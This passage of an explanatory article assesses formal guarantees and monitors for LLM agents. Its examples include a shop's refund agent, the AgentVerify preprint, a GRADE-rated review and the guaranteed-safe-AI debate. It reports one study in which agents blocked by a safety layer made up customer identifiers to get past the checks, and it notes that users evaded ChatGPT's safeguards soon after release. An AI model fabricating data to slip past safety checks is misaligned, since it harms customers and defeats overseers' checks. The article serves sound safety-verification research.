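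For illustration, they assume that the three guarantees hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. By the union bound, all three hold together at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77%

of the time. A better figure requires conditional probabilities, such as how often the second guarantee holds when the first one does. If these are 94% for the second layer and 96% for the third, the result is

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7%

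Such sums are easy to get wrong. One of the paper's formulas adds back the probability that two layers fail together, and the paper presents the result, 83%, as a lower bound. The exact calculation from the same numbers gives 82.6%, so 83% is an upper bound.

The paper also treats both 82.6% and 85.7% as exact, although they describe the same robot. They differ because their inputs conflict. The 82.6% figure is based on the first two layers failing together 2% of the time. Both then succeed 87% of the time, so the second succeeds in 0.87/0.95 = 91.6% of the cases where the first does, not the 94% used to get 85.7%. Both methods are correct, but they need consistent estimates.

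Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for an agent. Each step depends on earlier ones, the layers may share a language model, and a new language model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds a target for certification, not certificates anyone can use today. The shop can avoid some of the difficulty by testing complete requests, which requires estimating only one probability, but it must then repeat the whole test whenever it changes a component.

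### Five questions about a published guarantee

A reader can judge most claims by asking what property they cover, for which inputs and which artefact, under which assumptions, and who checked them. AgentVerify, from a single-author 2026 preprint, is a good test case. It makes the havoc assumption and checks the agent's sequence of actions against rules in temporal logic. Its main result comes from analysing logs after the agent has finished.

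| Question | The 200-euro limit | AgentVerify's main result |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | No order receives more than 200 euros | A recorded run obeys rules from a library of 23 templates |
| Over which inputs? | Everything the language model could return | 15 artificial scenarios and their safe counterparts |
| About which artefact? | A formal model that the payment code refines | Logs, translated into a small set of abstract states |
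| Under which assumptions? | The trusted base is correct, including complete mediation | The log is complete, and the translation and rules omit nothing important |
| Who checked it? | Dafny checks the proof, and people check the policy | The author, with two people labelling the scenarios |

AgentVerify's claim is strong for a single log checked against a single rule. The check is exact, and each violation comes with the sequence of actions that caused it. The check can also find harm spread over several steps, such as reading a file, converting the data and emailing the result, even when no single step breaks a rule.

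The claim is weak evidence about agents in general. The theory covers every run of a formal model, but the experiment checked only recorded runs. AgentVerify scored 86.67%, compared with 80.00% for simple checks before and after each action. These scores match 13 and 12 out of 15, so the lead appears to be a single scenario, and the difference was not statistically significant in the author's test.

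The weakest competitor, a small classifier trained on 200 logs, scored 13.33%. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, reversing every verdict would give 86.67%, the same as AgentVerify's score. The preprint instead defines accuracy as an average of two other measures, so this may not hold. The classifier only guesses from examples and verifies nothing about a network, so its failure does not support the preprint's claim that verifying neural networks directly is intractable.

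Timing matters most for the shop, because an analysis of finished runs can report a wrong refund but can't prevent it. AgentVerify also has a monitor that works during the run, but it did poorly because every catastrophic failure in the test spanned more steps than the monitor could track. Dantas and colleagues list AgentVerify as verification before execution, which doesn't fit its main result, and they rate the study at high risk of bias.

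### What the field's grades mean

In the same review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. None was rated High, two were rated Moderate, and seven were rated Very Low, the lowest grade.

A grade of Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false. Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of four problems: weak studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. GRADE's own rules start observational studies at Low, so Dantas and colleagues suggest stricter readers lower every grade by one level, which would make the two Moderate claims Low.

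One of the Very Low claims concerns the "verifier tax". In a single study of agents handling customer transactions, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up customer identifiers to get past the checks and then got stuck. The study used one benchmark and two fairly small open-weight models, so the 5% figure may not apply to the refund agent. The shop should still count correct refunds as well as blocked ones.

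The two Moderate claims also need care. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2,000-case safety benchmark, but that 2024 study doesn't cover today's agents. The other is that over 90% of language models' translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct, but this doesn't show that they have the right meaning.

GRADE is also designed for measured figures. Another claim rated Very Low is that enforcement during a run achieves 100% compliance in restricted settings. More trials would make that measurement more certain, but if someone proves that a checker blocks every forbidden action, more trials can only test the proof's assumptions.

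The review has weaknesses of its own. One person selected the original studies, and the team did not register its plan in advance. When the team repeated the search, it found only 13 of the 38 studies, and all three reviewers, including the one who made the original selection, judged three of those 13 ineligible. The counts are therefore less reliable than they look, though most of the claims with low grades received them simply because only one study supports each claim.

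### Can proofs cover the world outside the software?

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than an agent's software. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs could be the basis for AI safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues count that work as a central example of an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

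Dalrymple and colleagues first argue that testing has limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles, but the result may no longer apply once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

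Dickson replied in 2024 that the physical and social world is hard to capture in such models. The refund agent shows why this objection is serious. To prove that its emails never harm a customer, the shop would need a definition of harm and a model of how each customer might react. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They recommend building the world model cautiously, so that it includes more possibilities than can really occur. But if the model allows every possible reaction to an email, some reaction will be harmful, so only an agent that sends no emails can pass.

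Bridges are evidence for both sides. They show that people can model part of the physical world well enough to rely on the model, but a retrieval-augmented agent, unlike a bridge, may read messages from people who want it to fail.

Later work on agents has mostly limited its guarantees to a smaller part of the world. Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* supports Tegmark and Omohundro on one important point, since its proof holds whatever the language model does. Much of Dickson's objection still applies, because the proof stops at the interface and doesn't cover whether the kettle was broken.

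Bensalem and colleagues concede more to Dickson. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where achievable, but argue that noisy sensors and incomplete observations weaken such guarantees in practice. They also consider yes-or-no certification of a whole system ill-defined because language models are random. That last claim is too strong, since the 200-euro limit is a yes-or-no guarantee that holds even when the model is random.

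The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the possible harm passes through an interface that code can check. If complete mediation holds, all the possible harm from the refund agent's payments passes through such an interface. An agent whose main job is to advise people would do most of its harm through its text, and a proof about its actions would cover very little of that harm.
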